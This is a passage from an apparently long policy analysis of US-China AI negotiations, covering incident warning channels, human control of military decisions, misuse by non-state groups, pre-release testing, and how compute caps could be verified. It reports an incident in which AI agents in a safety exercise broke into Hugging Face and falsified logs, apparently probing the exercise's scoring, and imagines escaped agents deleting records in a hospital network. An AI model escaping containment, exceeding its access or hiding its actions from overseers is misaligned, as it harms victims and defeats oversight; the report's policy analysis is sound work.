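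The Cairo Review's claim is too strong when applied to rules of conduct, because the two governments reached all of these agreements while chip controls were in force. This was possible because the rules required little of China and gave it something useful in return. For example, a warning that a runaway American system is not an attack helps Beijing regardless of how many chips China has.

But the record doesn't show that Beijing would agree to such rules if Washington cut it off completely. The 2026 dialogue came after Washington partly loosened its chip restrictions, though few chips reached China. No second round followed the Geneva talks, which fits the view that restrictions make talks harder, but the makeup of the delegations and the change of American president could also explain it.

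The record provides less evidence about capability limits, since both governments rejected a slowdown for several reasons at once. The example with 10 units and 1 unit suggests that chip controls would make Beijing less willing to accept a cap, especially a cap on growth. But lifting the controls wouldn't be enough to produce an agreement, because Beijing would still have to fear the technology more than it wants to lead in it.

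### An AI dialogue tied to a trade truce

Because He Lifeng and Bessent lead both the trade and AI negotiations, trade could protect the AI dialogue or cause it to collapse. In New York, the American side complained that China had not done enough to ease exports of critical minerals to the United States. No progress on the complaint was reported, according to Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026), but the two men discussed an incident mechanism the same day. Neither government delayed progress on AI until there was an agreement on minerals.

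Beijing can also retaliate through trade, outside the AI talks. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which many observers saw as a reply to American chip controls. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Beijing later suspended the ban until 27 November 2026, and could have responded to the new chip rule by letting the suspension expire. Three days before the deadline, it announced a two-month extension. The restriction on exports for American military use stayed in place, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

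Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch", according to The Straits Times. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted to do. Both accounts suggest that Beijing would first use minerals or trade measures if Washington went further. Beijing would gain little by cancelling an incident channel that also protects China, although it has suspended other channels with Washington over unrelated disputes.

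The truce may also restrain Washington. HeadTopics cites American media reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits. "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," he told reporters on the day the Commerce Department issued its rule. The presidents also have an incentive to focus on easier subjects. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips and could build trust.

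This protection depends on both leaders wanting calm. Xi has reason to want it before the Communist Party's congress in 2027, where he is widely expected to win a fourth term. Trump has faced more pressure from critics of China since his party's defeat in the midterm elections. On 25 November his administration announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. According to The Straits Times, people familiar with the details said the total rate would not exceed the level agreed with China, but Beijing reserved the right to respond.

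The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and China's suspension of its minerals ban ends on 27 January. Data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies must have licences by about 17 February. If Washington refuses many of these licences, He Lifeng and Bessent will have to deal with the consequences in the same talks that are supposed to make the AI incident channel work.

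## The rules now under discussion and what they leave undefined

Bessent has named four subjects that US-China rules might cover: AI incidents, human control of military decisions, misuse of AI by non-state groups, and the testing of models before release. Only a channel for AI incidents appears in texts both sides have published. For all four subjects, the governments still have to agree on definitions that officials could use to decide what to do.

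### The AI incident channel

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Xi seemed convinced at Woodside in 2023 that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI. But in Geneva the next spring, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical.

Two incidents in 2026 made that position hard to defend. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, more capable model. OpenAI was running many copies of the models as agents in a safety exercise. VOA reported that nearly 700 of these agents took part in the break-in and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. METR, a research organisation that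 investigated the breach in August, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the exercise's scoring worked. The second incident involved a foreign government, though an allied one. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

The September texts don't define an incident. Bessent first proposed alerts for national security incidents, and in November he described prompt warnings about serious ones, according to Sputnik. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an incident could be a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

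Analysts have suggested narrower and broader triggers. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) would include unexpected behaviour by frontier models and notices about software vulnerabilities.

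| Trigger | Agent enters a foreign website and does no damage | Agent shuts down a foreign hospital by accident | Model behaves dangerously inside its developer's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Notice | Notice | No notice |
| Serious harm (Chan) | No notice | Notice | No notice |
| Unexpected model behaviour (Xiao) | Notice | Notice | Notice |

A harm threshold would produce few false alarms, but the warning would often come after the damage. Xiao's broader trigger could give earlier warning, but it would require American companies to disclose laboratory failures to a rival government. Triolo's trigger, unauthorised access, is probably the most workable of the three, because such access is easier to recognise than "serious" harm and reporting it would reveal less than reporting a laboratory failure.

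A deadline for giving warning needs a defined starting point. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the rule had given OpenAI 24 hours from that discovery, the warning could have come as late as 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

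A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. Triolo says both countries first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to state authorities, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts under the law only if it causes death or injury, so the law might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. According to 华尔街见闻, California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that Washington might move slowly on cooperation with China and that his state could go first. However, California can't represent the United States in a crisis.

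China's amended Cybersecurity Law now covers AI, and in July, according to Xinhua, Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a significant cybersecurity incident and most other network operators four hours. Beijing could therefore learn quickly that a hospital is under attack. But the rules apply mainly to network operators, so China would need a separate rule to make a Chinese laboratory report that its agent had escaped into someone else's network.

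It is also unclear who would answer a call. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but neither runs a cyber defence centre. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side together, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Triolo wants dedicated technical staff based in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Xiao suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, because governments have the authority to manage a crisis, though companies and universities have most of the expertise. Melanie Sisson, a Brookings scholar, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

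The governments haven't said what a warning must contain. To be useful, it would have to give engineers the accounts and internet addresses the agent was using, the time it escaped, the instructions its developer had given it and a way to block it. It would not need to include the model itself or details of how the company had trained it. Describing the software flaw that let the agent in would help the victim fix it, but would also give Chinese intelligence a way into other systems that still have the flaw.

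### An escaped agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American company is testing several hundred agents in a data centre, and some of them escape through a fault in the barrier. At two in the morning Beijing time, they enter the network of a Chinese hospital group. They create accounts, copy files and delete the records of what they did.

Two hours later, the scheduling and scanning systems fail and the hospitals start turning ambulances away. The operator reports the failure to the authorities. By six o'clock, Chinese analysts have traced the traffic to American servers. The traffic could have come from American intelligence, criminals renting servers or a runaway system. The deleted records make an accident seem less likely, but the agents at Hugging Face also tampered with logs, and there was no sign that a person had ordered it.

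Beijing now has to choose a response. It can disconnect the hospitals and block the traffic, which is safe but may disrupt treatment. It can also hack the American servers to stop the agents, which Washington may take for an attack, or alert its military. Officials who suspect that the hospitals are only the first target will find it hard to wait.

At half past six, a Chinese official uses the channel to ask whether the US government knows anything about the attack. The American duty officer doesn't, because the company hasn't noticed that its agents are missing. The officer can truthfully reply that, as far as the officer knows, the United States did not order the attack, and that officials are asking the companies, but a government that had ordered it could give the same reply.

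If the company finds the fault by nine, Washington can send the agents' account names and addresses and say the company will shut the agents down at 9:30. Chinese engineers can check that the names and addresses match their own records and that the activity stops on time. This would show that the Americans now control the agents, but not that they never ordered the attack. If some agents have copied themselves to other servers, the activity will continue after 9:30 and an honest message will look false.

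A warning is therefore most useful if it arrives before Beijing has to ask. Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing initially sees a 50% chance of a deliberate attack, and believes that if the American government were behind such an attack, it would send a false accident warning 10% of the time.

| Share of real accidents in which Washington warns Beijing in time | Chance of an attack if a warning comes | Chance of an attack if no warning comes |
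|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 82% |
| 15% | 40% | 51% |

If Washington usually warns in time, a warning is very reassuring, but silence makes Beijing much more suspicious than if no channel existed. Beijing would still hear nothing in a fifth of accidents, and would then put the chance of an attack at 82%. If Washington rarely warns in time, Beijing learns little from either a warning or silence. The rules should therefore let the victim ask what happened, and should require a prompt reply even when the answer is "we don't know yet". The two sides would also need to practise using the channel, since an official who has never used it may not know whom to call at the companies.

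### Human control of military decisions

The November understanding, as Bessent describes it, requires humans to be "involved" in military decisions, which could mean at least three things. A commander could approve an operation and leave AI systems to choose the targets and timing for days afterwards. A person could approve each strike before a weapon fires. Or a person could watch while the system attacks by itself, and step in only to stop it.

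Bessent's requirement that a human be involved when a major operation is launched is best read as requiring human approval of the operation as a whole. It would let a general sign one order and leave the rest of the campaign to machines. His reference to "any military decisions" that AI makes could mean that a human must approve each strike, or only that a human can veto it. TechRadar notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. They also haven't said whether a large cyberattack counts as a military operation.

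A commander could satisfy any of these versions while relying on machine advice. A general might approve a plan that software drew up from its own estimate of the enemy's strength. If software proposes 300 targets over a ten-hour night, an officer who must approve every strike has two minutes per target, enough to check a list of protected sites but not to re-examine the intelligence. A supervisor with a veto can comply by doing nothing. Requiring approval for each strike demands the most attention, because someone has to act every time, but it doesn't guarantee independent judgment.

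Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. He said that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The same pressure would affect American officers. Liao also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. Such scenarios would help the governments choose which decisions to reserve for people.

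A stronger rule would require the person to see evidence that the system did not produce, and to have enough time to weigh it and the authority to refuse. Both armies could still build better targeting systems under this rule, but they would have to use them more slowly. They would probably want an exception for defence, since people react too slowly to stop incoming missiles and some warships have guns that fire at them automatically. The text would then need to define defence, because an army could describe a strike on a missile launcher as defensive.

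Xi's public call for human control of AI covers both military and civilian systems and doesn't specify when a human must act, so China could accept any of the three meanings without contradicting that call.

### Keeping dangerous abilities from non-state groups

In May, Bessent announced the aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, and China has a similar aim. According to Xiao, the chair's statement at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July called for more cooperation to stop terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks from abusing AI. Neither government has said what its companies would have to do.

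The rules needed depend on how a group gets a model. It might steal the files, buy access under a false name, trick a safe model into giving dangerous answers or download an open model. Governments could respond with rules on computer security, customer checks, filters and open releases, respectively. The first three would cost companies money and lose them some customers, but companies could keep building more capable models.

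Anthropic used two of these methods in 2026. Its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws, so the company withheld it from the public and gave access to selected organisations that wanted to strengthen their own systems. It then released Fable 5, a version that blocked sensitive questions about cyberattacks and biology. Brookings reports that access to Mythos grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The policy was meant to keep Mythos from criminals, but it also prevented Chinese banks and hospitals from using the model to protect themselves against attacks they might face. Washington is unlikely to change this, since many of the model's defensive abilities would also help a state carry out attacks.

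Rules on open models would divide the two governments more. Almost all of China's models are open-source, so users can download them and remove the safeguards. A ban on openly releasing models with dangerous abilities would be a rule of conduct, since developers could still train them and sell controlled access, but it would fall mainly on Chinese companies. Brookings expects Beijing to see American pressure for such rules as a disguised attempt to hold China back. The Trump administration also promotes American open models. Open models help defenders too. Xiao writes that one from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the Hugging Face breach.

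Xiao proposes that the governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. She puts both proposals under misuse by non-state groups, but criminals won't observe a voluntary list, so the lists would matter mostly as promises by governments. The governments would have to specify whether a state may enter a rival's power grid to prepare an attack without carrying it out, and whether the promise covers hackers who sometimes work for a government and sometimes for themselves.

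Biology is the easier place to begin. Both countries belong to the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, so neither would have to give up a weapon it claims a right to own. They would still need to decide how much help a model may give. A model that repeats a textbook adds little danger, but one that explains why a particular experiment failed could give a small group the expertise it lacks. Knight and Singer's test could measure how much a model helps by comparing people using AI with people using only published literature. The governments would then have to choose the largest difference they would accept.

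### Sharing methods for testing models

An exchange of testing methods would require the least from either government. Brookings suggests that it cover, among other subjects, ways to keep a model inside a safe environment. The Hugging Face breach makes that subject especially urgent, because the agents escaped during a test. Better methods for finding dangerous abilities could make such escapes more likely unless laboratories also improve their barriers.

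The governments haven't settled which models the exchange would cover. Before the September talks, Triolo thought the two sides might try to agree on basic terms such as "what defines a frontier AI model", the Washington Examiner reported. Bessent's phrase "before their release" is also unclear, because it might mean before the public can use a model, before selected customers can, or before the company's own staff can.

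The experts would also need protection from their own governments' suspicion. Xiao says that American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they worry taking part in technical talks could make future travel harder. She recommends meeting online or in third countries, and setting up a joint technical group that meets regularly. Public accusations about security make such cooperation harder. She describes how Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported a backdoor in it. American officials, she says, considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. A shared test could help settle such disputes, but either government might also use the results to keep the other's products out of its market.

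### When a testing rule becomes a capability limit

Whether a testing rule limits capability depends on what the test measures, when the developer must pass it, and what happens if the developer fails.

| Duty | What a developer may do after a bad result | Kind of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Share test methods | Release the model, use it in-house and train the next one | Rule of conduct |
| Run a test and report the result | The same, though the government now knows | Rule of conduct |
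| Pass with safeguards on before public release | Add safeguards and try again; use the model in-house meanwhile | Rule of conduct that can delay sales |
| Pass with safeguards off before public release | Use the model in-house or release a weaker one | Limit on the capability of public models |
| Pass before in-house use | Keep the model in a test environment | Capability limit if developers need the model to build the next one |
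| Pass before further training | Stop training until the model passes | Capability limit |

Suppose the governments allowed the release of a model only if it answered fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests. A developer could add filters until the product passed, much as Anthropic added safeguards to make Fable 5 out of Mythos. If the governments instead required that the model be unable to find unknown flaws in common software even with its safeguards removed, filters would not help, and the developer would have to release a less capable model.

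The rule for in-house use matters more as AI does more of AI development. A test required only before release would not have covered OpenAI's escaped agents, so the governments might want companies to test models before their own staff use them. But a company that can't use its newest model in-house can't use it to help design a successor, so a safety check meant to prevent escapes could slow development almost as much as a pause in training.

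Current proposals differ in how far they go towards a limit. Brookings would consider red lines and release restrictions only after the two sides have built some trust. It reports that Triolo would go further and have the governments define red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and non-state use. Those would mostly be rules of conduct, but Brookings thinks even they are more than the next talks can achieve. Xiao calls for agreement on "predeployment testing expectations", which could mean anything from a shared checklist to a pass mark.

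The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes moving from sharing methods to imposing duties. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri 2026), published in Caixin, he points out that incident notices work only after something has gone wrong. He argues that the next subject should be what developers have to do before they release a powerful system, and he sees an idea that has become American policy as an obstacle. A duty to run tests or install safeguards would still be a rule of conduct, but it would become a capability limit if some models could not meet it in any form and their developers had to build weaker ones.

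McGuire openly favours limits. Brookings quotes him as seeking safety agreements that would place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Trump's "joint guardrails" could fall anywhere on this scale. According to KJZZ, he told reporters that AI "may be too super", which suggests he is concerned about the power of the systems as well as their use. But he has also promised not to accept rules that hold back American companies.

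Officials on both sides are wary of moving from rules on conduct to limits on capabilities. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". Kratsios wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Both governments would therefore find it easier to sign an agreement on testing if it stated exactly what a developer must do after a failed test and whether the developer may keep training in the meantime.

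## Could either side tell whether the other complied?

Some rules would be easier to check than others. A very large training run is hard to hide, but a rule requiring an officer to decide on strikes is hard to verify because nobody outside the army can see whether the officer really did. Opponents of capability limits therefore go too far when they say that neither country could check whether the other was keeping one. Supporters of narrow rules often say their own proposals avoid this problem, which is also too broad.

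Training a frontier model requires chips, buildings and electricity, and outsiders can observe all of these to some degree. The R Street Institute objects that a compliant AI research programme looks like one that violates a treaty, which is nearly true of code and ideas because they leave few physical traces.

### What outsiders and inspectors can observe

Chip sales are the earliest evidence of whether a side is complying. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), it is feasible to follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site because there are so few suppliers.

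Sales records show how many chips exist and who first bought them, but not what the buyers do with them. Chips are also easier to trace to an owner than to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located the sites that house only 15% of them. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government could probably do better. A government would learn less from TSMC's records about chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers.

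Satellites can find data centres without the owner's permission, and the best clue is the cooling equipment. About 10,000 H100s fit in a building of 2,000 square metres but need a row of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have even one. In one open study, a program recognised every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a single study doesn't establish the smallest detectable size and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A satellite image shows how much computing a site could do, but not which model it is training.

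Electricity records show whether a site is running. Data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, but so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines. A foreign government would need the power company's cooperation to get these records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study has measured how often monitoring power use would raise a false alarm.

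Governments can collect satellite images and intelligence reports without the other side's help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates these methods from those that need the other side to grant access. The most informative evidence needs access, because only records from inside a data centre can show what its chips did.

Inspectors could compare a site's total chip-hours with the jobs its operator has declared, though a stricter limit on training would require more exact accounts. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 90 days they supply 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 20 million of those hours, the other 1.6 million could supply about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about twice the ceiling on a training run in MIRI's draft treaty, but only about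 0.2% of the 10²⁷ that some other proposals would allow.

Inspectors could check whether the records are accurate by rerunning a sample of the declared work on a computer that both governments trust and comparing the results. The developer's code and data would be at risk unless that computer was very secure.

Insiders can report things that no sensor picks up, such as a project's purpose. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest because they need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people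 know about a violation and how loyal those people are. These methods would help China more than the United States. More than a thousand employees of American AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", while a Chinese engineer who reported a violation to foreigners would probably risk prison.

### How ready the methods are

According to IFP, no AI verification technology is mature, and barely 50 people worldwide work on it, even by an optimistic count. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement now would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it, because inspectors could not tell dangerous work from harmless work.

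Two reports from before 2026 were more hopeful about the longer term. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including rapid progress in AI methods and easy training across many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long individual verification methods would take. They have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume a political effort like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

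| Method | What it could show | Estimated readiness | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of declared data centres | How many chips a site holds | Ready now | Ansari |
| Register of chips and owners | Where each declared chip should be | Less than a year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Timing of signals between a chip and known servers | Roughly where the chip is | Needs engineering but no basic research | Ansari |
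| Simple devices outside the chips | Whether network traffic or power use fits the declared work | Perhaps several months of focused effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | Whether the chip did the work its operator declared | Two to five years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Counter inside new chips | How many operations each chip performed | 18 months to four years to develop, then four years to spread | Ansari |
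| Digital lock that several governments must open | Whether all of them approved a training run | Speculative, with no prototype | Ansari |

The estimate for devices outside the chips is the most doubtful, because Baker and colleagues see unsolved problems in analysing the data from them. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. These mechanisms may also come too late, because governments can require new features in AI chips while a handful of companies make them, but that will become harder as China builds its own chip industry.

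The two countries would find it particularly hard to trust each other's hardware. Nvidia could put a counter in its chips, but Beijing would have to trust the readings from an American chip, and Washington would have the same problem with a Huawei chip. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They see better prospects for simpler devices outside the chip, which the two countries could examine or build together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's connection to the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors.

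Dodge and Hochberg argue that effective verification is impossible because companies won't open their proprietary models to inspectors. In theory, cryptography could partly answer this objection. As a data centre worked, it would produce short codes that could later be used to check which model, program and data it had used, but that wouldn't reveal them. The developer would then bring the files to a neutral data centre that both governments had built and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the codes, run the agreed checks and release only the results. Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for such a centre among the tasks that still need research.

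Small trials were under way in 2026. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes its pilot, which reruns declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo builds this technology, so its confidence is weak evidence that verification will work, but the test site's results could be much stronger evidence.

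### One large training run, now and in two years

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and a developer has chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at that limit takes 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds. To finish it in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the developer needs about 160,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they draw about 225 megawatts.

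These inputs are reasonable for H100s. The chip can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, so the example assumes it does useful work at about 40% of its top speed. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW a chip, and cooling adds to that. Koopmanschap and Barten round to 1 kW, which would lower the total to 160 MW. Extending the run to 180 days would halve the number of chips needed, and so would using newer chips that are twice as fast. But even half of 225 MW is more than ten times the level at which the satellite study found every site.

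Based on estimates from Epoch AI and Stanford, the run would also occupy nearly a fifth of the computing power that Chinese companies were known to own at the end of 2025, so Washington would be looking for a large share of a small stock. Beijing would have a harder task, because a 1.3% error in its count of the chips that the five largest American owners hold would be as big as the whole run.

Better methods shrink these numbers quickly. MIRI's draft treaty cites a threefold increase in training efficiency each year. A more pessimistic assumption is a sixfold increase.

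| | Today | In two years, at 3 times a year | In two years, at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations for the same result | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| H100s needed for 90 days | 160,000 | 18,000 | 4,500 |
| Power | 225 MW | 25 MW | 6 MW |

At the slower rate, the run would still be visible from space after two years and would take almost three years to fall below 10 MW. At the faster rate, that would take about 21 months.

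A cap fixed at 5 × 10²⁶ operations would remain fairly easy to check but would soon limit very little. After two years, a developer could comply with it and still build a model that would take between 4.5 × 10²⁷ and 1.8 × 10²⁸ operations with today's methods. If the governments lowered the cap to keep pace with better methods, they would have to monitor much smaller sites.

Monitors would also have many more small sites to watch than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If a monitoring system flagged 1% of compliant sites each year, it would raise about 10 false alarms among 1,000 sites and 200 among 20,000. Inspectors would have to visit the flagged sites to clear them, and every visit could expose secrets.

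Existing proposals differ widely in how small a training run inspectors would have to detect. About 320 H100s, drawing less than half a megawatt, could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Reaching 10²⁷ operations, the ceiling in two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would take about 320,000 H100s and 450 MW over the same period. Satellites could help enforce the higher ceiling, but enforcing the lower one depends on a register of chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring registered chips stays technically feasible as the ceiling falls, though it costs more.

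Training across several sites gives governments another reason to count chips instead of buildings. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier training. If it can, inspectors will have to add up all the chips used to train a model, wherever they are. Satellites could spot each of ten 22 MW sites, but the images would not show that the sites were training the same model. Some sites might be in third countries where Chinese companies rent chips, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would need help from governments that had not signed it.

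A count of training operations also misses the extra computation that some models use to improve their answers. It can miss later training too, because developers typically need less than 1% of the original computation to adapt a finished model to new tasks. To enforce a cap on computing during use, inspectors would have to examine how companies serve ordinary customers, whose data is often confidential. Governments could test what models can do instead of counting operations, but Scher and Thiergart say the science of such tests is still at an early stage. Testers would also need proof that they had the model the developer was using.

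### Which rules of conduct can outsiders check?

A government's silence about an AI incident may come to light later, when the victim traces the attack or an employee talks. The public knew about the Hugging Face break-in, for example, before OpenAI could have told Washington whose agents were responsible. But to prove a breach of a warning rule, the victim must also show that the other government knew in time. If a model misbehaves inside a laboratory and harms nobody, outsiders may never hear about it.

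Each government could estimate how reliably the other reports incidents by comparing the warnings it receives with the incidents it discovers independently. Suppose Beijing discovers five American accidents in Chinese networks, and Washington had warned it about four. The best estimate is that Washington reports 80% of such accidents, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. If incidents were rare, it would take many years to build a convincing record. Harack and colleagues also considered a more ambitious arrangement, in which states prepare to detect and respond to computing emergencies. They thought states could not verify this arrangement today but might be able to after five years of work.

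The difficulty in verifying a ban on AI attacks against power grids is identifying the attacker. Harack and colleagues add that a robust agreement against creating cyberweapons is infeasible because states can develop and stockpile them in secret.

Rules on testing are easier to check when anyone can download the model. MacCarthy proposes that a neutral technical body set standards on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and that authorised auditors certify models before release. Americans could download many Chinese models and repeat the tests without Beijing's help. The Chinese could not do this with closed American models, so they would have to trust the auditors or obtain access. MacCarthy expects Beijing to require its developers to close their most capable models, which would reduce this difference.

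Rules on military AI are much harder to verify. A record might show that an officer approved a strike at 2:14 in the morning, but not whether the officer had time to examine the target or felt able to refuse. To find out, inspectors would need to see the intelligence and the software's advice, which would also be useful to an enemy. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of effort. Such weapons move around, and the armed forces that own them have strong reasons to keep rivals from inspecting them.

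Nuclear command is even more secret. To confirm that China was keeping the commitment Biden and Xi made in Lima, an American inspector would have to examine how Chinese leaders receive warnings and send orders, and could learn how to cut them off from their forces. Neither government would ever allow the other to make such an inspection. The Soviet Union brought Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering a nuclear counterattack, into service in the mid-1980s, and the Western public did not learn about it until the early 1990s. Published doctrine and intelligence reports can offer clues, but outsiders cannot establish whether a country's nuclear command system uses AI.

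### What inspection would show and expose

According to Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control, inspections must reveal compliance without revealing too much else. The table shows how the main candidates for a US-China agreement fare on that test.

| Agreement | What someone must see | Who could see it | Secrets that inspection would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about serious incidents | The incident, and when the government learned of it | Victims, researchers and insiders, often late | Security flaws and the developer's failures |
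| No AI attacks on civilian infrastructure | The damage, and who ordered the attack | The victim sees the damage; intelligence agencies may trace the source | How each side traces attacks |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Command software and procedures | Only the state that owns them | How to disrupt its nuclear forces |
| Human approval of major military operations | Who decided, on what evidence and with how much time | Only the armed forces concerned | Targets, intelligence and tactics |
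| Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups | Customer checks and the security of model files | Companies and their auditors | Customer lists and security weaknesses |
| Tests before public release | Test results, and proof that the released model is the one tested | Anyone, for open models; auditors, for closed ones | Dangerous test questions and model files |
| Cap on the size of training runs | All large groups of chips and the work they do | Satellites can find large sites; inspectors must check the work | Training methods, customers and national security projects |
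| Freeze on new AI chips | Chip production, sales and imports | Chipmakers, customs officials and inspectors | Factory capacity and hidden suppliers |
| Speed limit on AI that improves itself | How much research AI does, and how fast models improve | The developer, its staff and resident evaluators | Research plans and unreleased models |

Either country can make some of these inspections less intrusive on its own, before negotiating anything. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI data centres away from sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that foreign inspectors could one day visit without seeing it. This would be easiest for new data centres, because moving military work out of existing ones would be slow and expensive.

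## How earlier rules and earlier limits held up

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, but the two countries still warn each other before they test long-range missiles. They agreed to do so in 1988, and *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found no reported disruption since then, even during the war in Ukraine. This rule of conduct has outlived every limit on the missiles themselves. But other rules of conduct failed within a few years, and one of those limits led the two superpowers to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles.

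### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

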